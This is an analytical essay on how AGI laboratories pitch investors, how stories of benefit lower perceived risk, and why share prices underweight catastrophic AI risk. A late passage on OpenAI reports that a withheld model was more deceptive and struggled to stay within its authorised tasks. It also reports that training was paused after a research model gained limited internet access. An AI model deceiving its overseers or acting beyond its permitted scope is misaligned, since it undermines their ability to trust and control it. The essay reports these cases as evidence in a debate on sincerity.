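The end point has shifted since then. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Belsunces Gonçalves cites later reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass this test with a very popular chatbot that fell well short of the charter's definition, or fail it after building what the charter describes if competitors did the same and drove prices down. In 2025,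 OpenAI dropped the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many.

### Anthropic's closing window

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In April 2023, weeks after the company released its first Claude model, TechCrunch reported on the slides Anthropic was showing to potential investors. The company wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic said such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

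Investors in experimental companies normally benefit from waiting for results, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's investors do when they pay in stages. But if the companies leading in 2026 can never be caught, an investor who waits until then to see who is winning has missed the opportunity. The claim that they can't be caught has some basis, since a company with the best model earns the most money to spend on the next one and can use the model to help build it, but it also helps anyone trying to raise money.

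Investors could check much more of this pitch than of DeepMind's two steps. It included a budget, a period and a year by which the race would be settled, though "ten times more capable" has no agreed unit. Investors in 2026 have put billions of dollars into laboratories that did not exist when the supposedly decisive models were in training, so evidently not all of them think it is too late for new entrants.

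### Laboratories without a product

Safe Superintelligence's pitch offered no product short of superintelligence itself. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that superintelligence was "within reach" and that the company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They presented having no other product as a safety measure, because it would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". That may well be right, but customers also provide evidence of progress, and outsiders cannot tell steady progress from none if a company sells nothing until it has built superintelligence.

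*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Sutskever's company has released no research or product to the public since its launch, though its investors may have seen more in private. Its valuation has nonetheless reached a reported $32 billion. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's plan might change, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because he saw value in letting the public encounter powerful AI.

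Safe Superintelligence is one of the neolabs, research-first AI start-ups that raise very large sums before they have a product or much revenue. Rojas reports one count of more than 40 neolabs that had raised over $40 billion since 2024, and a narrower count of 29 that had raised $23 billion. In one study, under 35% of neolabs had anything for sale. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly passed $100 million in annualised revenue in September 2026. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company with a couple of dozen people, had no product or revenue when it raised $1 billion that autumn at a valuation of $6 billion, up from $1.5 billion nine months earlier.

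Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round, in December 2026, is among the largest of these deals. In the announcement, Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, says the company wants to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster. He writes much more about people than about the technology. Thousands applied for jobs within a day of the launch, the founders held more than 400 interviews before they had an office, and three members of the 43-person founding team hold the ACM Prize in Computing. The round comes to about $28 million per team member. More than 200 individuals, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, invested alongside the venture capital firms.

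Dean doesn't mention danger or claim that other people would build the technology less responsibly. He gives no deadline, only a forecast of "a lengthy and impactful journey". His announcement is a short, cheerful blog post, so we may learn little from its omissions about what he told investors. But it does show that a founder with a strong enough record can announce a billion-dollar round without most of the usual claims.

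Mirendil, another San Francisco laboratory, had a result to show when it raised $1 billion in November 2026. This was its Series A, the round that usually follows the seed, and it came five months after a $200 million seed round. Rojas (2026) explains in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that the company's pitch is that AI agents can do the hands-on engineering of a large laboratory, which would let tiny teams do frontier research. In October, Mirendil had disclosed that one researcher, working with agents, had pretrained a model from scratch in three and a half months. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, and computing for the whole project cost less than $10 million.

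That result supports the pitch, but if a single researcher can do this for $10 million, it is unclear why Mirendil would need $1 billion, enough for a hundred such projects. Presumably it intends to build far larger models, in which case investors still have to guess whether a method that worked on a small model will work on those. Mirendil's platform also runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own, so the company is promising to compete with large laboratories partly by using their products.

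### A founders' letter with revenue behind it

By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, it could point investors to existing customers rather than hypothetical ones. Its website for the share offering reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months.

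The older parts of the pitch are still there. The website opens with the sentence "AI will have a vast impact on the world", which is unconditional and doesn't mention who will build the AI. The next sentence presents Anthropic as a company dedicated to securing the benefits and reducing the risks. A reader who accepts the first sentence has only to decide whom to trust with the technology. Further down, above a link to the founders' letter, Anthropic does attach a condition, "If managed well", to its list of benefits, which are faster science, much higher economic growth, cures for major diseases and answers to "problems that have resisted generations of human effort".

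In their prospectus letter, Anthropic's founders present the danger of AI as part of the company's reason to exist. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes them as writing that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that people can use anything so powerful for ill as well as good. They write that they founded Anthropic largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The prospectus also has 93 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic files for IPO* (CBS News, 2026) quotes another part of it, where the company describes the spread of AI through the economy as "one of the largest opportunities in history to improve how humans live and work".

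Anthropic backs its claim to be a responsible builder with its legal structure. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own company, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders. Because Anthropic promises to weigh profit against its mission, these terms are friendlier to investors than OpenAI's were in 2019, when OpenAI told investors that its mission came before profit.

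A critic disputes this claim in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that the pressure to raise money and keep up with rivals influences Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety commitments do. The critic also sees no clear account of how the company would decide to stop scaling up its models. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports similar doubts about how the company's commitment to safety will hold up now that the public can buy its shares.

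In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also says that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, Anthropic is still telling investors, as it did in 2023, that the window to compete is closing, but it now has a large business to lose.

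### Two essays for the general public

Company leaders also address the public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000 words) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Although Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both essays.

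In the first move, which Barkett calls self-exemption, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. In teleological naturalization, the writer presents AGI as the next step in a history that nobody chose. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to an Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed and expensive decisions to "deep learning worked".

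Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a risk and then carrying on as before. Altman admits that the story won't be entirely positive, but in the same sentence calls the upside so tremendous that people owe it to themselves to find a way through. The last operation, implicit indispensability, works by omission. Neither man discusses his company's revenue, investors or competitors, and both use a "we" that can mean humanity or the firm. The future they describe seems to readers to need such companies, although neither man asks readers to support one.

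Barkett takes the resemblance between essays by the leaders of two competing companies as a sign that their position pushes them towards this kind of story, whatever their personalities. Two essays are too little evidence to establish this, especially since Altman and Amodei used to be colleagues, they read the same people, and Amodei published a few weeks after Altman. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and the study includes no comparable company that tells a different story. The method also doesn't measure whether readers believed either essay or whether any investor acted on one.

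Counting an admission of risk as another way of promoting AGI also means that no chief executive's essay could count against the theory, whether it ignores danger or discusses it. Barkett sees this problem and proposes that a real concession should narrow the claims that follow. Amodei arguably passes this test. He names five things that would limit even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of experiments and the need for data. He estimates 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, while leaving open the possibility of far more. This is still a huge claim, but readers can dispute the limits and the estimate.

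Altman's essay is also more of a fundraising text than Barkett's reading suggests. Altman writes that without enough infrastructure, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over", and that making computing power abundant requires lots of energy and chips. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round nine days after he published the essay.

### Nine uncertainties

Belsunces Gonçalves looks at a wider range of statements and asks why such promises last so long. He argues that nine uncertainties sustain deep hype, which is hype built on promises that nobody can check yet. Four concern what "AGI" means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

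Uncertainty about AGI gives companies more freedom in what they promise. If nobody has settled what AGI would be used for, a health ministry and a chip-maker can both see their own interests in it. Uncertainty about AGI's effects can also create business opportunities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped found Worldcoin, which offers to verify people's identities as AI becomes widespread, a problem OpenAI may help to cause.

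The argument about timing is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that predicted dates for AGI often shift with funding cycles and competitive pressure, which keeps the goal permanently out of reach. He shows that leaders disagree. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and said the following January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the first statement is about when superintelligence might arrive and the second is about knowing how to build AGI, so they don't contradict each other. Showing that funding affects the predicted dates would require comparing each leader's forecasts with their company's funding rounds. The forecasts of DeepMind's founders don't fit the theory well. Hassabis had a twenty-year project in mind in 2010 and was still pointing to 2030 in June 2025. Legg has kept repeating his estimate of 2028.

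Those dates are now close enough to test, if people can agree on what would count as AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves is persuasive on this point. A date does little to make a promise checkable if the company can choose its definition of AGI when the date arrives.

### The case for promising first

People who raise money for AGI can answer that they need capital before they can prove anything. OpenAI did first try to rely on donations, which came to about $130 million. In December 2018 Musk warned its other founders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and the large models that made the company famous came after it had taken investors' money. If founders could promise only what they had already demonstrated, most of these laboratories would not have raised enough to buy their computers.

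The companies can also say they hid very little. OpenAI told investors to think of themselves as donors. Legg put AI at the top of his list of dangers while his company was looking for money, and Anthropic has warned its shareholders at length about catastrophic harm. Amodei explains in his essay that he had mostly avoided talking about benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. Warnings may make a company more impressive to its audience, but they still inform that audience of the danger.

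Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic who has spent years warning about AI, has defended investing in it. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a LessWrong discussion, he describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds and that Anthropic would probably have turned to venture capitalists without him. Here an investor is making the inevitability argument from the companies' own pitch. The argument may be correct for any one investor, but if every worried investor follows it, their combined money might make a difference. Tallinn grants that this criticism is fair when he treats his choice as a policy shared by similar people.

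The need for early capital is a good reason to tell investors what an experiment costs and why it might succeed. Founders sometimes also use it to justify claims that AGI is inevitable, that latecomers will never catch up or that one company is safer than the rest, but each of those claims needs its own evidence. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, made a much narrower argument for his company. He said demand for AI will outgrow the supply of chips and data, so even a 10% improvement in what each chip can do would be worth a great deal. Investors valued his company at $6 billion, more than the $5.1 billion they had put on Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to discover all knowledge. This shows that founders can raise a billion dollars without a product or a promise to transform civilisation, though not that modest promises attract higher valuations, because the two deals were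 months apart and the teams are different.

### What revenue changes

The pitches differ most in what they gave investors to examine.

| Company and date | What it promised | What investors could examine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | To solve intelligence, then everything else | The founders' research records |
| OpenAI, 2019 | AGI that benefits everyone, with returns of up to 100 times | Published research, but no revenue |
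| Anthropic, 2023 | A model ten times more capable, for $1 billion over 18 months | A newly released product |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | A safe superintelligence and nothing else | The founders' research records |
| Mirendil, November 2026 | Frontier research by very small teams | One model, built for under $10 million |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cures, faster growth and safer AI | Accounts, customers and $17.0 billion in quarterly revenue |

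The order of the rows shows that pitches have not simply become more solid over time. Safe Superintelligence had less to show investors in 2024 than Anthropic had the year before, and the neolabs of 2026 went back to pitching their founders' talents while older companies were publishing accounts. If anything, the older companies' success has made such pitches easier. An investor in DeepMind had to believe both that somebody could build highly capable AI and that customers would pay for it. By 2026 Anthropic's sales had largely shown that customers would pay, and a neolab with no revenue could cite those sales as an indication of how much it might earn.

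Revenue shows that customers find today's models worth paying for, which could remain true if progress stopped tomorrow. It doesn't settle whether a company will build AGI, or whether AGI will do what its makers promise, but it does affect how much investors lose if those promises fail. If Safe Superintelligence's research comes to nothing, its investors lose almost everything. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shareholders bought $81.3 billion of stock in November. If Anthropic's research also came to nothing, they would still own part of a very large software business.

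Anthropic is nevertheless spending in the expectation of becoming much larger. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate, the company takes in about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal nearly twelve years of current revenue. Such commitments run for years, and a company that has just grown twelvefold may well grow enough to meet them. But Anthropic can do so only if much of the growth it has described to investors happens.

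## How stories of benefit change the perception of risk

Anthropic's prospectus combines the founders' hopes for AI with a long list of risk factors. In principle, investors could judge the two separately, since a laboratory's potential to help cure cancer doesn't make it less likely to lose control of its models. But in experiments, people who read only about a technology's benefits also tend to lower their estimate of its risks.

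### The affect heuristic

People usually judge more useful technologies to be less risky. They rate vaccines and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and food additives as risky and not much use. Yet among the technologies in use, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low. This was a correlation, so it left open whether the liking produced the ratings or the other way round.

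*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people use affect, the feeling of goodness or badness that something evokes, as a mental shortcut when judging risks and benefits. A person asked about the risks of nuclear power consults this feeling instead of working through the hazards, and consults it again when asked about the benefits. Someone who feels good about nuclear power would therefore judge its risks to be low and its benefits to be high.

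In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feeling. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. The evidence was weaker when correlations were calculated for each student. These averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

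In their other experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the texts described either high or low benefits without mentioning risks, or high or low risks without mentioning benefits. The high-benefit text on nuclear power could appear in an AGI company's pitch slides. It promises electricity in "an almost unlimited amount" and a great contribution to national prosperity.

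Students who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information about benefits. Across all 12 combinations of text and technology, the shifts in the two ratings correlated at −0.75. But for individual students, a text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the wrong way in 23%.

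Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plans. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on average, and reading about high risks lowered perceived benefit by 1.01 points. But reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier, and risk ratings in that group fell by 0.14 points. Nobody read a neutral text, so the best estimate of the effect of reading about high benefits is probably the gap between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups, about half a point out of ten.

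Neither team showed that feelings cause the effect. Participants may have reasoned that people wouldn't use a technology so widely if it were very dangerous, or they may have taken "risky" to mean "bad". The explanation matters because people who infer safety from long use have no grounds for doing so with AGI, which nobody has built yet.

### From nuclear power to AI investors

Surveys about AI also find that perceived risk tends to be lower where perceived benefit is higher. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.52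 across topics rather than across people.

These correlations don't show that praise makes AI seem safer. The 71 developments ranged from AI improving people's health to AI destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15, so someone who drew the grimmer ones would have reported more risk and less benefit regardless of their general feelings about AI. The weaker correlation among experts may mean that they judge risk and benefit more independently. However, they also gave risk less weight, with benefits counting about three times as much as risks in their overall judgement of AI, compared with twice as much for the public.

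An experiment on factory robots comes a little closer to testing whether stories of benefit change how people perceive risk. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 Germans one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. Those who read a favourable article rated the risks about 6 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who read an unfavourable one. (The paper prints the risk averages the wrong way round, apparently because the scale measured safety.) But some of the favourable articles said that robots reduce accidents, so readers may simply have believed that claim.

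None of these experiments tested professional investors judging an AI company, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to them. The nearest evidence that Efendic and colleagues cite is a 2000 study of financial assets by Yoav Ganzach. People tended to expect high returns and low risk from the same unfamiliar assets, but they expected risk and return to rise together in familiar ones. A laboratory with no product is a very unfamiliar asset, so investors might judge it in the same way, but venture capitalists can spend weeks on a decision and pay specialists to look for problems.

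An enthusiastic investor might underestimate both the risk of losing money and the risk of a catastrophe, or might be realistic about the money and never think about the catastrophe. Participants in the experiments gave ratings, not probabilities, so the results don't show whether half a point corresponds to a fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%.

### Unlimited benefits and harmful delays

Founders can also make a specific danger look smaller by comparing it with a benefit that has no limit. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying in a 2023 interview that AI's benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". An investor can estimate what a cyberattack would cost, but nobody can estimate a benefit that is beyond imagining, so the benefit can always seem larger than the damage.

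Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and a 10% chance of a success worth $500 billion. On average it would do $100 billion of damage for $50 billion of benefit, so it should not go ahead. If the founder persuades everyone that success would be worth $100 trillion, the average benefit becomes $10 trillion and the damage looks trivial, although the project is as dangerous as before. A critic can do the reverse by calling human extinction an unlimited loss, which makes any ordinary benefit look trivial. It is more useful to ask how much of the benefit people would lose by building the technology more slowly or carefully.

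Some investors argue that delaying AI would itself do great harm. In his 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) quotes another line from the manifesto, "societies, like sharks, grow or die", as an example of the ideology behind technology hype.

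If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, every year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But with roughly 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. Including future generations, whom this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for delay. The disagreement is therefore about how much safer another year of work would make AI.

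Talk of delay may also affect how carefully investors think. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis argue that hype creates an illusion of a closing window of opportunity. If investors respond as the Australian students did, those who feel they must commit within days may rely more on their general impression of a company. This is speculative, since the students had only 5.2 seconds, but it would mean that the closing-window claim in AGI pitches lowers perceived danger even though it is not about danger.

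### The safer-builder argument

AGI companies that present themselves as responsible builders argue that delay achieves little if careful laboratories wait while careless ones carry on. Altman, for example, wrote in 2023 about how best to "carefully steward AGI into existence". This argument makes danger a reason to invest, because the more somebody fears AI, the more important it seems to fund the most careful builder.

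The argument needs three premises:

- Somebody will build dangerous AI whether or not this company does.
- This company would build it more safely than the others.
- Its entry won't make the others hurry or take less care.

Suppose other laboratories are certain to build such a system, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A new laboratory has a one-in-four chance of building it first, and would halve the chance of catastrophe if it did. The table shows the overall risk when all three premises hold, and when one of them fails.

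| Situation | Risk without the new laboratory | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 20% | 17.5% |
| There is only a 50% chance that anyone else would build it | 10% | 13.75% |
| The new laboratory is no safer than the rest | 20% | 20% |
| Competition raises the risk from rivals to 25% | 20% | 21.25% |

In this example, the new laboratory makes the world less safe if its competition raises the risk from its rivals above about 23.3%. The margin is small because the rivals are three times as likely to succeed first, so a small change in their behaviour matters more than the newcomer's own care. The newcomer could also reduce the overall risk to 16% by publishing safety research that cut the rivals' risk to 18%.

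The belief that somebody else will build powerful AI is much easier to hold in 2026 than it was in 2010, partly because people acted on it. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and people who left OpenAI went on to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Each group wanted to make AI safer, and each added another AI developer.

Investors will find it harder to check whether a company is safer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. If so, a company can start out safer than its rivals and lose that advantage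 by competing with them.

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Anthropic could still be the most careful laboratory, but without a plan it is hard to say whether the company would halve the risk or barely reduce it.

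The launch of ChatGPT casts doubt on the claim that a responsible newcomer leaves its rivals' behaviour unchanged. Bareis describes how Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine while Google worked on its own chatbot. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, told the *New York Times* that the company had to compete, and that Microsoft's decision "was the end of the holiday period". OpenAI set off this competition, though it might have come anyway, since Meta had released a chatbot three months before ChatGPT.

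### Whether warnings advertise the product

In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but calls the results bad instead of good. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds is repeating the app maker's sales pitch to advertisers. Vinsel mostly criticized academics and journalists, who may help to sell a technology without meaning to.

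Bareis makes a stronger accusation against the AI industry, arguing that talk of an apocalypse drew the greatest possible attention to chatbots and crowded out questions about misinformation and who controls the data and infrastructure. He examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles, dating from November 2022 to August 2024. He points out that no company paused development after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month halt, although Elon Musk and other industry figures had signed it.

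His method can show that warnings and promises appeared together, but not that the warnings brought in customers or capital. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so by classing the warnings as hype he assumes they are wrong. Models have become far more capable since the period he studied, which makes that assumption harder to defend.

Audétat suggests why gloomy predictions might attract investors. He argues that by about 2010, optimistic visions of technology had become too rosy to believe, and predictions of disruption sounded more credible. His main example is a 2013 study by two Oxford economists, who estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The study got enormous publicity, while a survey of experts who expected new jobs to offset the losses got almost none.

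Job losses are a special case, though, because employers save the wages that workers lose, whereas nobody would benefit from human extinction. Audétat mentions a Merrill Lynch forecast that AI could cut employment costs in manufacturing and healthcare by $8 trillion, which is alarming for workers and attractive to their employers. Audétat also reports that the excitement subsided in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Perhaps warnings help a company when they suggest that its technology will be very powerful, but hurt it when they show that the technology doesn't work properly or that people are already misusing it.

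The affect experiments give a reason to doubt the advertising theory. When Efendic and colleagues told people that a technology was risky, those people rated its benefits a full point lower. If investors react in the same way, warnings of doom should put them off. But the experiments' text about nuclear power described radioactive waste and accidents, which don't make electricity more useful. A warning that AI could outwit humanity implies that it would also be extremely good at ordinary work. Researchers could test how such warnings affect investors by giving them the same pitch with different warnings, or none, and asking how capable they think the technology is and how much they would invest.

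### Warnings that cost something

Many people who warn about AI have little to gain from its sales. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no AGI company to promote, signed the 2023 letters and took his concerns to the US Senate. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, though he has since invested in Discovery Loop. People without shares can still gain attention or research grants, but if warnings of doom were mainly a sales technique, we would expect them to come mostly from people with a financial stake in AI.

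Giving up money or status is better evidence of sincerity than words are. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Coxon's resignation looks like one, because he left the AI industry altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter that warned "the world is in peril". It is hard to say how costly their decisions were without knowing what either man gave up in pay and shares.

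Some people suspected a stunt because Coxon resigned just before Anthropic was due to publish its prospectus, but Coxon denied this. State of AI finds the theory implausible, since banks preparing to sell shares in a company that might be worth $2 trillion don't want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan. Hubinger had gone further, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within the decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Anthropic sold its shares successfully two months later, so his warning evidently didn't deter enough buyers to stop the sale, but we can't tell from this whether it attracted any.

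OpenAI has also dropped a release and paused work out of caution. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

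OpenAI's decisions to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and later to pause are some evidence that it takes the danger seriously, since a company that wanted only publicity could have talked about danger and released the model anyway. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, which would also make it a worse product. The later pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI gave up little enough that an insincere company could have made the same decisions.

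Private records would be better evidence of what executives believe than their public statements. If they give the same estimates of danger in board minutes and personal emails as they do on stage, they probably believe them. They would also seem sincere if they kept repeating their warnings when this threatened a sale, or if they supported rules that would bind their own company. Bareis notes that large technology companies lobbied against a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. This counts against the sincerity of any that had already warned of catastrophe, unless they had good objections to the bill's details. Warnings that grew louder before each funding round and faded when legislators proposed limits would suggest that a company was using them to raise money.

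A warning about AI can be sincere and still be good for business, so proof that the speaker means it wouldn't rule out a promotional effect. Investors may also end up favoring founders who give sincere warnings, even if nobody plans it. If investors are more willing to fund founders who describe AI as immensely powerful, founders who sincerely fear that power will raise money more easily than founders who think AI is an ordinary technology.

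## How catastrophic risk enters the price of a company

An investor could believe every warning Anthropic's staff have given about AI and still rationally pay close to full price for the company's shares. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price reflects only the dangers that would reduce those profits, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares.

### What a shareholder can lose

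Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company does $1 billion of damage, the victims can sue, and its owners bear the cost. If it does $100 trillion of damage, the victims can take everything the company has and still go almost entirely uncompensated. Shareholders lose no more in such a disaster than in one that barely bankrupts the company. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

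If an AI company caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Extinction would also make government bonds, gold and supermarket shares as worthless as AI shares, so an investor who fears it gains nothing by selling AI shares to buy something else. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected payout of every long-term investment by about 10%, which leaves their relative prices roughly unchanged. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny's 2007 description of extinction risks as market failures, in which a person who pays to reduce the risk enjoys "no perceptible benefit".

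### A safety measure that shareholders refuse

Suppose a laboratory is about to release a new system. If all goes well, the company will be worth $2 trillion. If the system causes a catastrophe, the company will be worth nothing and other people will lose $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. For $150 billion, the laboratory can buy a safety measure that makes catastrophe five percentage points less likely and success five percentage points more likely.

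| | Shareholders | Society, including shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between success and catastrophe | $2 trillion | $102 trillion |
| Average gain from the measure (5% of that) | $100 billion | $5.1 trillion |
| Cost of the measure | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Result | Loses $50 billion | Gains $4.95 trillion |

The shareholders refuse, and they would refuse even if they agreed with everyone else about the size of the danger. Better-informed shareholders would refuse with more confidence.

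The founder can change shareholders' minds by promising more. If they believe that success would be worth more than $3 trillion, a five-percentage-point higher chance of success is worth more than $150 billion to them, and they approve the measure. So a promissory narrative can favour safety when a measure costs money, but it doesn't help when the measure delays the release. Suppose instead that the measure causes a delay that gives a rival a 7.5% chance of capturing all the value. If success is worth $2 trillion, the delay also costs shareholders $150 billion on average. But this cost grows with the promised value, as the benefit does, so they refuse however much the founder promises.

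Liability law does some good in this example, because a company that expects victims to take everything it has gains $100 billion by preventing the catastrophe. A company that could survive the catastrophe and keep its profits would gain nothing by preventing it. But the law can't raise the gain above $100 billion, because the company has nothing more for victims to take.

Insurance could in principle bring the missing $100 trillion into the company's accounts. An insurer would charge for the risk, and the company could reduce its premium by becoming safer. But if such a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium would be $1 trillion a year, almost fifteen times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. No insurer could pay the claim, either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover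 a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The US Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the law caps their total liability. The insurance and the fund can compensate victims of a moderate accident, but in the worst accidents the public bears the costs above the cap.

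The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If such accidents were 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe, extra damages of $100 billion per accident would on average cover the missing $100 trillion, and a very large company could pay that. If they were only ten times as common, the damages would have to be $10 trillion each, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Courts would also have to estimate how much more common these accidents are than a catastrophe that has never happened.

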